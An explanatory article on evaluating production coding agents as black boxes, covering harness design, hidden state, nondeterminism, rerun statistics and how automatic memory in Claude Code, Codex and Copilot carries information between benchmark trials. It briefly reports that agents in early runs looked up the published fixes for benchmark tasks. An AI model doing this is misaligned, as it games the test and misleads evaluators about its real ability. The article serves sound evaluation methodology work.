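# Evaluating production coding agents as black boxes: hidden state, automatic memory, version drift and reproducible results

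## What a production coding agent is and what an outside tester can see

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads a project's files, runs commands, edits code and runs tests, mostly without help from a person. A production coding agent is one that a company or an open-source project sells or releases as a finished product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A developer typically installs the agent on an ordinary computer, starts it in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) and types a request such as "fix the failing tests".

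Black-box evaluation means testing a system only through its inputs and observable outputs. For a coding agent, this usually means giving it programming tasks and checking the resulting code with automatic tests. Besides the typed request, the agent may take in settings from the user's home directory, notes it wrote in earlier sessions and switches its vendor sets remotely. It may also update itself between runs. As a result, two runs that appear identical can start under different conditions.

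### Model, harness and product

The language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. The harness is the software around the model that lets it do these things. It includes the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools, the code that manages what the model reads, and the loop that calls the model repeatedly. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

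Harnesses differ greatly in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and identifies the same seven subsystems in each: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents (helper agents that the main one starts), and ways for users to add extensions. The research agent mini-SWE-agent covers these in roughly 100 lines of Python, with a command shell as its only tool and no sub-agents. Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and a plugin marketplace. The product also includes parts outside the harness, such as the installer, the user's account and the vendor's servers.

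"Harness" has a second meaning in this field, which causes confusion. An evaluation harness is the software that feeds tasks to an agent and scores the results. Barbaste and colleagues point out that an agent harness wraps a model to make it act, while an evaluation harness wraps an agent to test it.

### One bug fix through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

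The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. The user's request is a small part of it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex puts before the request: general instructions for the model, tool definitions, a description of what the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions from the user's settings and instruction files, and a note naming the working directory and the command shell.

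The harness then sends the context to the model. In the example, the model replies with a request to run `npm test`. This reply is only text, so the harness runs the command on the machine and adds the output (three failures) to the context. On the next call, the model requests `auth.ts` and the matching test file, and the harness supplies both. The model then requests an edit and a second test run, and this time all three tests pass. Finally, the model writes a sentence saying that the bug is gone. This message contains no tool request, so the loop ends, and the session leaves behind the message and an edited file.

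The model itself retains nothing between calls. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness resends the whole conversation each time, including the system prompt and tool output. A stray line that enters the context at the start is therefore sent to the model at every later step. It may drop out only when the context nears its size limit and the harness replaces older messages with a summary. The summary can also omit instructions the user gave early on.

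Anthropic and Bolin define "turn" differently. Anthropic counts four turns in this session, three with tool requests and a final one without. Bolin counts everything from the user's request to the agent's reply as one turn, so the same work would be a single turn in Codex. Comparing turns per task between the two products would be meaningless unless the tester recounted them using one definition.

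### The adapter's place in a test

No one operates the agent by hand in a large evaluation, so the tester writes an adapter, which is code that installs and configures the agent, starts it on a task and collects a record of what it did. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of small coding models across several harnesses, describes light adapters that start each harness and connect it to the researchers' own model server without changing how it normally works.

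An adapter can be short. The *Agent introduction* for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, requires an installation script, the command that starts the agent, and some environment variables (named settings that a program can read when it runs). The evaluation framework Harbor includes integrations for Claude Code, Codex and other agents. It distinguishes agents that run inside the task's container, an isolated environment with its own files, from agents that run outside and send commands in.

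The adapter is short, but its settings are part of the experimental design. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, Codex's scripted mode starts in a read-only sandbox, so the agent cannot fix anything unless the adapter grants write access. The adapter in Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* downloads the current stable version of the agent unless the tester chooses one.

Some adapters also sit between the agent and the model. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), can run a command-line agent in a sandbox and pass its model calls through a proxy, which lets the tester see the traffic. Rerouting the calls can also change how the agent behaves. Anthropic's *Environment variables* notes that sending Claude Code's requests to a host other than Anthropic's turns off, by default, a feature that lets the model search for external tools and load them when needed.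 UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* warns that web search, page fetching, code execution and remote tool servers may run at the model provider, so an agent can reach the network even from a sandbox container that has no connection of its own.

### What is in view and what is not

The tester writes the prompt and can inspect the project's files before and after the session. Both Claude Code and Codex can also print a stream of events, one per line, as they work. Codex's stream includes commands, file changes, web searches, plan updates and token counts (tokens are the chunks of text that models read and write). Claude Code's stream includes a start-up record that lists the model, the tools and the loaded plugins.

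The program also returns an exit status, a number that scripts use to check whether it finished normally. Claude Code returns zero when its loop ends normally, even if the bug is still there. According to Anthropic's guide to scripted use, if the tester's configuration for an external tool server is invalid, Claude Code skips the server, carries on and still returns zero. When an adapter is capturing the program's output, the failure appears only in a field of the start-up record, so a tester who checks only exit codes would unknowingly score an agent that lacked one of its tools.

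Reported costs and usage can also be inaccurate or incomplete. Claude Code estimates the dollar cost on the user's machine, and this estimate can differ from the bill. Its basic usage field counts only the main loop, so the tester has to read a separate field to account for sub-agents. After a crash, the cost fields may read zero.

Much of the rest is partly or wholly hidden from the tester. The model runs on servers that the tester cannot inspect. In Codex, Bolin explains, OpenAI's server also decides the order of the first items in the prompt and controls the content of the system message. The tester receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning, but the full version is encrypted. Vendors can also change an installed program through feature flags, which let them turn features on or off remotely.

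Coding agents also act in the background. By default, Claude Code sends operational metrics and error reports from the user's machine when it connects directly to Anthropic's service. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it also checks a site's name against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains before it fetches a web page. An edit to that list could change which pages the agent can read. Ben Sghaier and colleagues illustrate their paper with a bug fix in Qwen Code, another command-line agent, in which a notice at the bottom of the screen shows that the program had updated itself automatically. The event stream is also incomplete, since by default Claude Code omits the text that sub-agents write, though it includes their tool calls.

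A tester would most like to read the assembled context, and can recover some of it. Claude Code adds its own material during a session, including instruction files and a note when a file the model has already read changes on disk. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, unexpected behavior, such as an extra line in a commit message, may come from one of these additions. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* documents a way to export traces to one's own server, but the export is off by default and omits prompt text and tool content unless the tester enables them. The complete system prompt appears only in a detailed tracing mode with a further setting switched on, and the program truncates it at 60 KB by default. Anthropic recommends that mode only for debugging.

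An open-source harness removes some of these obstacles. Anyone can read the code of Codex's command-line program, including the instructions bundled with it, though the published source does not cover what happens on OpenAI's servers. A tester who scores Codex on the files it produces is doing black-box evaluation whether or not they have read the source, because the term describes a method of testing.

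### Why people test the whole product

A tester could avoid much of this by calling the model directly from a small loop whose code they fully know. That is often a better way to compare two models, but it doesn't test the production agent, which is what most people want to evaluate.

A buyer wants to know how the tool will behave for its intended users. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) advises testers to match the test environment to their audience first, arguing that a gain measured with a command-line agent on Linux is irrelevant to developers who work in a code editor on Windows. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate each pair of harness and model as a unit, because the same model can cost different amounts and fail in different ways in different harnesses.

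Some of the behaviour that safety evaluators care about exists only in the product. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier reviews most of the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. A test of the model alone doesn't include that classifier, so it can't show which actions the classifier blocks or allows. Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* packages Claude Code and Codex so that evaluators can run these products on tasks in the Inspect framework.

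*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a weakness of the whole-product score. Whether the final code passes its tests depends on the model, the harness, the tools, the feedback and the difficulty of the environment, and the score does not separate their effects. A buyer can accept this, but a researcher who wants to know why one agent beat another needs further experiments that change one part at a time.

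### Hidden state

Hidden state is anything outside the declared task, prompt, model name and settings that can make two runs with the same declared inputs differ. A run here means one attempt at every task in the test.

Microsoft describes one of its own tests, which checked whether agents would choose Azure, its cloud service, when the prompt named no provider. The agent chose Azure, but the test ran under a user account named "azureuser", and that name appeared in every file path the agent saw. The testers could not tell whether the agent already preferred Azure or the account name had influenced it. Nobody had declared the path as a setting of the experiment. If they had, it would have been an ordinary variable that they could change before running the test again. What counts as hidden therefore depends partly on how much the tester declares.

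Two runs can differ even when every file and server is the same, because models generate text partly at random. This randomness is separate from hidden state, which has a definite value at a given moment, whether or not the tester can find it out.

Where hidden state is stored largely determines what a tester can do about it. The table gives one example for each combination of the two. Much of the state a tester can reset is also readable, so the middle column lists cases where resetting is the useful step. The last column lists cases where the tester can only note the circumstances.

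| Where it lives | The tester can read it | The tester can reset it | The tester can only record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Words in the project's folder path | Uncommitted edits left by an earlier attempt | Package versions the agent installs when the project does not fix them |
| User's home directory | Personal settings that add tools or commands | Automatic memory, the notes an agent keeps from earlier sessions | A saved account login that the program renews as it runs |
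| Installed program | Instructions bundled with an open-source harness | The release that the adapter installs | The system prompt that a closed harness assembles during a session |
| Vendor's servers | The model that a default setting selects, as the start-up record reports it | Feature flags, where the program can fall back on built-in values | The system message that the server adds to the prompt |

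If a project includes a lockfile, which lists exact package versions, every installation gives the same result. Without one, the agent chooses the versions itself, which Microsoft regards as a skill worth testing. A tester who wants to observe this skill has to leave the versions open and record what the agent installed. OpenAI tells people who run Codex on a personal account to let the program refresh the saved login file and to keep the new copy for next time, so restoring the whole home directory from an old backup could leave the agent unable to sign in.

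A tester can control only some of the settings on the vendor's side. Claude Code's default model depends on the user's login method and subscription, so two testers who leave the model unset may be testing different ones. Naming the model explicitly removes that difference. Anthropic's release notes also list an environment variable that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, so that every flag takes its built-in value. This gives the tester a fixed starting point, though perhaps not the configuration that customers have that week. There is no such switch for the server's own system message. The tester can record the date and the model name, but if the vendor later changes the message, nobody outside the company can go back and run the old one.

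## What makes a result reproducible when every run differs

A tester who cannot restore a vendor's old servers cannot repeat a run exactly. The result may still count as reproducible, because people use the word for three standards. The strictest is identical output, where the repeat produces the same text, commands and edits. A looser one is the same pass rate, where the repeat solves the same share of tasks within the tester's stated margin of error. The third is the same conclusion, where another team on its own machine also finds, say, that one agent beats another, even if its scores differ.

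### Identical output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that serves the model picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text.

In practice, a model set to temperature 0 often doesn't give the same output for the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which an open-weight Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

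The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digits can change which one ranks higher, so a user's output can depend on how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, does not prevent this, because the seed controls how tokens are picked and not the arithmetic that comes before (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

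People who run a model on their own hardware can remove the effect. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a test workload from 26 seconds on the standard software to 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later implementation. A tester who uses a vendor's hosted model cannot make this change.

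Coding agents also turn small differences into large ones, because each command's output goes back into the context and influences the next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show this with two attempts at the same bug in Django, a Python web framework, both at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

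### How much the pass rate varies

The same researchers measured how much such differences change a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with automatic tests that check each fix. They tested three open-weight models in two research harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times. That gave 60,000 trials, each a single attempt at one task.

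The pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs of model and harness. It also changed what the test measured. The pass rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable may therefore get a lower score that still varies.

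Bjarnason and colleagues also work out how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the tester wants to detect, then

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points from a single run of each agent.

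*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal and that testers should measure the spread in their own setup. Production agents shorten or summarise long conversations, but neither research harness does, and Bjarnason and colleagues leave the effect on variance to future work.

### Random variation and bias

Averaging over repeated runs reduces only errors that differ from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two random errors. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently on different attempts, and averaging over attempts reduces it. Data noise arises because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have contained. Repeating the same questions does not reduce data noise, which matters whenever the tester wants to generalise beyond those questions.

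Bias is an error that pushes every run in the same direction. Suppose the standard deviation of scores between runs is 1.5 points. Averaging nine independent runs cuts the random error to 0.5 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. But if a hidden setting lowers every score by 6 points, the average is still 6 points too low, and the smaller error bar makes it look more trustworthy.

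Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a bias of that size. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and changed only the computing resources available to each container. The pass rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended resources, partly because strict limits killed containers during brief spikes in memory use. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under strict limits and 0.5% without limits. But beyond about three times the recommended resources, the pass rate rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could install large libraries and run heavy test suites. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Rerunning only the strict setup would not have revealed this bias, because every run would have had the same limits.

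Hidden state can add random variation or bias to a comparison, depending on when it changes. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, though they did not measure the effect. If a tester spreads the runs of two agents over the same hours and days, the time of day mostly adds random variation, which averaging reduces. If one agent always runs in the morning and the other at night, the difference in timing biases the comparison. The "azureuser" account name in Microsoft's test was the same in every run, so repeating the test would not have removed its influence.

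### The rerun as a yardstick

A pass rate can stay almost the same from run to run even when the agent solves different tasks. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of an early coding agent on 300 tasks scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. The flip rate is the share of tasks that pass in one of two runs and fail in the other.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, use the flip rate to test whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same one. They ran each of seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product with a full set of tools. They hosted two Qwen models on their own servers and ran the other five through their vendors: Claude Opus 5.5, HY4-Preview, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. None of the harnesses sends a temperature or similar setting,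 so each model ran with its provider's defaults.

Liu and Han used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, dropping eight that need a public web service. The hard set holds the 45 tasks that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and the pool holds the other 447, of which 445 could usually be scored. All seven models attempted the hard set and four attempted the pool. Agents had no web access, because in early runs many had looked up the published fix. Every model had at least one rerun, meaning a second run with nothing deliberately changed, and five had reruns in all three harnesses.

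| What changed between the two runs | Hard tasks that flipped (median) | Similarity of the edited files (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Changing the harness flipped the results of as many hard tasks as rerunning the agent with the same harness. The agents also edited much the same files in both cases, even though the harnesses gave the model different tools. The flip rates were still similar without the Claude models, whose reruns agreed unusually well, with a median of 15.6% for a rerun and 13.3% for a change of harness.

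Equal flip rates do not prove equal pass rates. If 13% of tasks flip and all of them favour the same harness, that harness leads by 13 percentage points. Liu and Han therefore checked whether the wins repeated. On the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one harness in a pair passed a task in each of the two rounds of runs. The same harness won both times in five cases and the winner changed in seven, about what chance would give.

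### How large a gap chance can produce

The flip rate also gives the error for comparing two runs on the same tasks. Suppose an unchanged agent runs twice on n tasks. For each task, let D be 1 if only the first run passes, −1 if only the second passes, and 0 if the outcomes agree. The first run's pass rate minus the second's is the average of D over the n tasks.

Because nothing has changed between the runs, a task is as likely to flip in one direction as in the other, and the expected value of D is zero. The variance of D is then the expected value of D². D² equals 1 when the task flips and 0 when it doesn't, so this variance is simply the chance that the task flips. Averaged over the tasks, that chance is the flip rate, f. If the trials are independent given the task, the variances add up to n × f for the sum of all the Ds. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves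 f/n. The standard error is the square root:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(f/n)

With f = 0.13 and n = 45, the standard error is 0.054, or 5.4 points. About 95% of gaps between reruns should fall within 1.96 standard errors, so a gap under about 10.5 points is within ordinary variation. On the pool of 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a flip rate of about 7% between reruns, which lowers the limit to about 2.5 points.

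For two different agents, the exact variance is (f − d²)/n, where d is the true difference, so the formula slightly overstates the error. At a pass rate of 50%, treating the two runs of 45 tasks as unrelated samples, rather than comparing them task by task, would give a standard error about twice as large. The formula also assumes independent outcomes, so the real error can be larger if a server fault hits a block of tasks together or an agent carries notes from one trial into the next.

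The formula also relies on a bell-shaped distribution, which is a rough approximation here, because 13% of 45 tasks is only about six. McNemar's exact test does without it. The test ignores every task with the same outcome in both runs and treats each flipped task as a coin toss between the two agents. Six tosses have 64 equally likely sequences:

- A 5 to 1 split, or a more lopsided one, occurs in 14 of the 64 when either agent may be ahead, so p = 0.22.
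- A 6 to 0 split occurs in two of the 64, so p = 0.03.

On 45 tasks, the 5 to 1 split is a gap of 8.9 points and the 6 to 0 split a gap of 13.3. Only the second exceeds the 10.5-point limit, so the two methods agree here. With only five flipped tasks, even a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Liu and Han calculated that with 45 tasks and one run of each harness, a true difference of 13 points between the harnesses would show up as significant only about half the time. However large the difference, the chance of detecting it would stay below 80%, because too often fewer than six tasks change outcome between the two runs. They found that with about 445 tasks, one run of each harness has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 5 points. The vendor Zhipu AI has advertised a 2.4-point gain for its own harness over Claude Code, which is too small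 for even a 445-task test to detect reliably.

### Differences between the harnesses

Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Liu and Han also calculated how large a difference their results could rule out. They compared three pairs of harnesses on each of four models, which gave twelve comparisons on the pool. In eight, the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points above mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. An average difference of more than 2 points is therefore unlikely, even though these two harnesses send the most and the least text to the model with each step.

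On the hard set, each harness came first on two of the seven models, and there was a tie for first place on the seventh. The average differences between harnesses were 1.5 points or less, and their 95% intervals all included zero. Even an old release of Claude Code was within one task of the current one. Claude Code had no clear advantage with Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 either. It passed 36, 37 and 36 hard tasks in three runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 37 and OpenCode passed 38.

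In one comparison, a single run could have been misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the pool, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the rerun, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the difference was significant (p = 0.024) even after a correction for comparing three pairs. Across both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

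Some differences were too large to dismiss in this way. With Qwen3.8-27B on the pool, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single model response. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended at the limit and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit fourfold and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This increase is consistent with the explanation but not conclusive (p = 0.076).

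OpenCode did better with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the hard set, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the pool, the two agents were less than 2 points apart. A tester who tried only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenCode in general.

The effect of a setting can also depend on the harness. Turning off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers lowered its pass rate by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent. In the other two harnesses, the pass rate rose by 2 to 3 points, which is well within the noise.

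Costs differed more between harnesses than pass rates did. On the pool with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and on the hard set with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more per trial than the cheapest. On the hard set with GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, and the harnesses ranked in the same order by cost in both runs. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, which is not a detectable difference.

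Much of the extra cost comes from text the harness resends at every step. The system prompt and tool definitions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the smallest prompt does not always give the lowest bill. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with Claude Code's 104, and used the most tokens because its conversation kept growing.

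### The same conclusion from another team

Liu and Han's main result has some support from other groups. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three harnesses with two models and found pass rate gaps of 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap had an interval that excluded zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, describes HarnessTax, a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and the evaluation company Arena. The study ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi, with three attempts at each of 60 tasks. The choice of harness changed pass rates by only a few points but changed costs several-fold.

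Other researchers have reported far larger differences between harnesses. Liu and Han cite one comparison where scores for six harnesses spanned 23.8 points and another where scores for five harnesses spanned 27.4 points on a single model. Random variation between runs is too small to explain these gaps. In the second comparison, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, so how well the testers connected each harness to the benchmark may account for much of the spread. The finding of small differences therefore applies to mature harnesses that testers have connected carefully.

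Rankings are also easier to reproduce than scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a corrected version. The scores of 19 agents rose by as much as 12 points, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order). Even with a correlation that high, two agents with nearly equal scores can swap places, so it is weak evidence that their order would hold.

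Two teams can also get different scores because the computers running the tasks are set up differently. Anthropic began testing resource limits because its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard. The leaderboard's containers could briefly exceed their memory allowance, while Anthropic's system killed any container that did. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method and set time, processor and memory limits high enough not to affect the final scores. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

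## How automatic memory carries information from one trial to the next

The error formulas for comparing two runs assume that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one trial does not change the chance of success in another. Automatic memory can break that assumption because notes the agent writes during one trial can enter the context of a later one. The later trial has the same prompt, files and model but starts with extra information.

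### What automatic memory is

In both Claude Code and Codex, automatic memory is a set of text files in the user's home directory.

Writing a note does not change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the tester deletes the notes, the same model starts again without them.

A note on disk doesn't affect a trial until the harness or the model loads it into the context.

A tester has to request that an old conversation be reloaded, for example by starting Claude Code with the `--continue` option. Automatic memory loads without a request, even in new sessions. Claude Code's `/clear` command starts an empty conversation but keeps the memory notes, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026).

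Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md also load into new sessions, but people usually write them, and teams often keep them in the repository, where a tester can read them. The agent normally stores its automatic notes outside the repository, so a tester who inspects only the project's files will not find them.

### Claude Code loads notes at every start

Anthropic added automatic memory to Claude Code in version 2.1.59, in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it was on by default in June and September 2026. Soldani checked the documentation again on 12 November 2026, when the current version was 2.1.322, and found the same default for sessions on the user's own machine.

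Claude Code keeps one memory directory for each git repository. The directory contains an index called `MEMORY.md`, with one line per memory, and a separate topic file for each memory. Information passes between two trials in four steps:

1. During the first trial, the model writes a topic file and adds a line about it to the index.
2. When the second trial starts, the harness loads the first 200 lines of the index or the first 25KB, whichever comes first.
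3. The model reads the index along with the rest of its context.
4. If a line looks relevant, the model opens the topic file with its ordinary file tools.

The second step needs no tool call, so a tester who checks only the agent's tool calls for memory use would see the topic file being opened but could miss the index.

The contents of the notes have changed. In June 2026, Anthropic listed build commands, debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude saves. By September, the list had four types: facts about the user, corrections from the user, project decisions that the code does not show, and pointers to outside information. According to the September version, Claude also skips anything it can work out from the code, including file paths and debugging fixes.

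In a benchmark, a debugging note from the first attempt could contain most of the answer for the second. Notes that follow the September description should contain less of the answer, and an unattended trial has no user to make corrections. But the model chooses what to save. Soldani warns that it may save something that applied only to one situation, and that nothing reviews an entry before a later session uses it. The model also doesn't save something in every session, so one of two identical runs may leave a useful note while the other leaves none.

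Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the user or the model removes them. A tester who returns to a machine months later may therefore start with notes from earlier sessions whose transcripts are gone.

### Fresh worktrees that share notes

A git worktree is an extra working folder attached to an existing repository. It has its own copy of the files, so testers can start each attempt from the original code by creating a new worktree for it.

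In Claude Code, however, all worktrees of a repository share one memory directory, so a second attempt in a new worktree gets clean files but also the first attempt's notes. The newsletter Engineer's Codex described an earlier arrangement in which each worktree had its own memory directory. Anthropic changed this in version 2.1.63, at the end of February 2026. A test procedure that relied on worktrees to isolate attempts would have stopped isolating them after that update, even if the tester had changed nothing.

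Anthropic says that worktrees and subdirectories of one repository share notes, but does not say whether separate clones do. A tester who uses clones should check where the notes are saved. Notes are not shared between machines, so a run spread over four computers can produce four different sets.

Since version 2.1.234, a tester who chooses a custom configuration directory can also fix the name of the project folder inside it. An adapter might do this to keep the session files in a predictable location. All projects started with this configuration then share one memory directory, so a note from a task in one repository can reach a task in another.

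### Codex writes notes after a delay

Codex prepares its notes in the background from earlier conversations, which it calls threads. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, as it stood in May 2026, Codex waits until a thread has been idle for some time so that it does not summarise unfinished work. It also skips very short threads and removes secrets from the text it generates.

The timing depends on several settings. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gave these defaults:

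- A thread must be idle for six hours. Users can choose any value from one to 48 hours.
- Codex considers threads up to 30 days old.
- It processes up to 16 threads in each pass, and a pass begins when a new session starts.
- It keeps up to 256 recent extracts, which it combines into shared notes.

Codex extracts information from each thread and then merges the extracts. According to *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026), the resulting `memory_summary.md` goes into the system prompt at the start of a session, while `MEMORY.md` is a longer file that the agent can search. The name `MEMORY.md` may cause confusion because in Claude Code it refers to the file that loads at the start.

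Separate switches control whether new threads can become notes and whether new sessions load existing notes. In April 2026, both were on by default once the user had enabled the memory feature. If the tester turns off only note creation, every trial can still read older notes but adds none. If the tester turns off only note loading, the trials cannot read each other's notes, but their threads can still become notes that a later run can read if it has loading turned on.

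The feature as a whole was off by default in May 2026. At launch it was also unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's forum that quotes the company's changelog, reports that OpenAI later extended memories to those regions and left them off by default there. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI in Europe*, dates the extension to 16 June. The changelog entry does not give the default for other regions, so the May default may have changed there. A tester should check the setting on the installed version and record it.

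### Results that depend on the clock, region and quota

Codex waits before it writes notes, so the timing of a rerun can affect which notes are available. Suppose a tester has enabled memories, kept the April defaults and finished a run at noon on Monday. A rerun at 2 p.m. cannot use notes from that morning, because none of the threads has been idle for six hours. A rerun on Tuesday can use those notes, but its first session starts the background pass that writes them, so the first few tasks may begin before the notes are ready and later tasks may begin with them.

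A run of 500 tasks leaves 500 threads, which take at least 32 passes to process at 16 threads each. Codex keeps only the 256 most recent extracts, so the order of the tasks affects which ones contribute to the notes.

Codex can skip a memory pass when the user's remaining usage allowance falls below a threshold. Two testers could therefore run the same tasks with the same settings, and only the one with enough allowance left would get new notes. The tester's region had a similar effect before June 2026, when a tester in London could not use a feature that a tester in New York could turn on.

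Memory features can also use up the allowance. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes a preview feature that built notes from images of a Mac user's screen, and warns that its background agents used the allowance quickly. *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that one user found 572 background summaries had taken 16% of a five-hour allowance.

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which gives information another way to enter the notes. *Computer History* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the feature records activity on a Mac, such as clicks, typing and switches between applications, and saves summaries in Codex's memory folder. The user has to opt in, and the feature doesn't work with an API key. Vaughan's sample summary names a source file that the user edited and a pull request (a proposed code change) that the user viewed. If a tester looked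 up the published fix for a benchmark task on the same Mac, a similar summary of the tester's activity could show the agent where to look, even though the answer had not appeared in any earlier trial.

### GitHub Copilot checks notes against the code

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a similar feature called Copilot Memory. *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced on 4 March that GitHub had turned it on for everyone with those two individual plans. GitHub also offers it to organisations on the Business and Enterprise plans, which the announcement does not cover. A tester therefore needs to know which Copilot plan the test account uses.

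Copilot's agents store facts about a repository, such as coding conventions and files that depend on each other. Each memory belongs to a single repository, and Copilot checks it against the current code before using it.

That check protects developers from outdated notes, but it may be less useful in a benchmark. Each attempt begins with the same faulty code, so a note about which files the fault involves stays accurate. The check should reject a note about code that an earlier attempt added, because the tester has since restored the original files.

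### How notes can raise a score from 50% to 66%

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose an agent passes a task 50% of the time when it has no notes. Its first attempt always leaves useful notes, whether it passes or fails, and every later attempt passes 70% of the time. The later attempts add nothing more. If the tester makes five attempts in sequence and never clears the notes, the expected pass rate is:

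(0.50 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 5 = 0.66

The tester would report 66% for an agent that passes 50% of the time when it starts fresh. The extra 16 points are a bias, so averaging over more sequences would not remove them.

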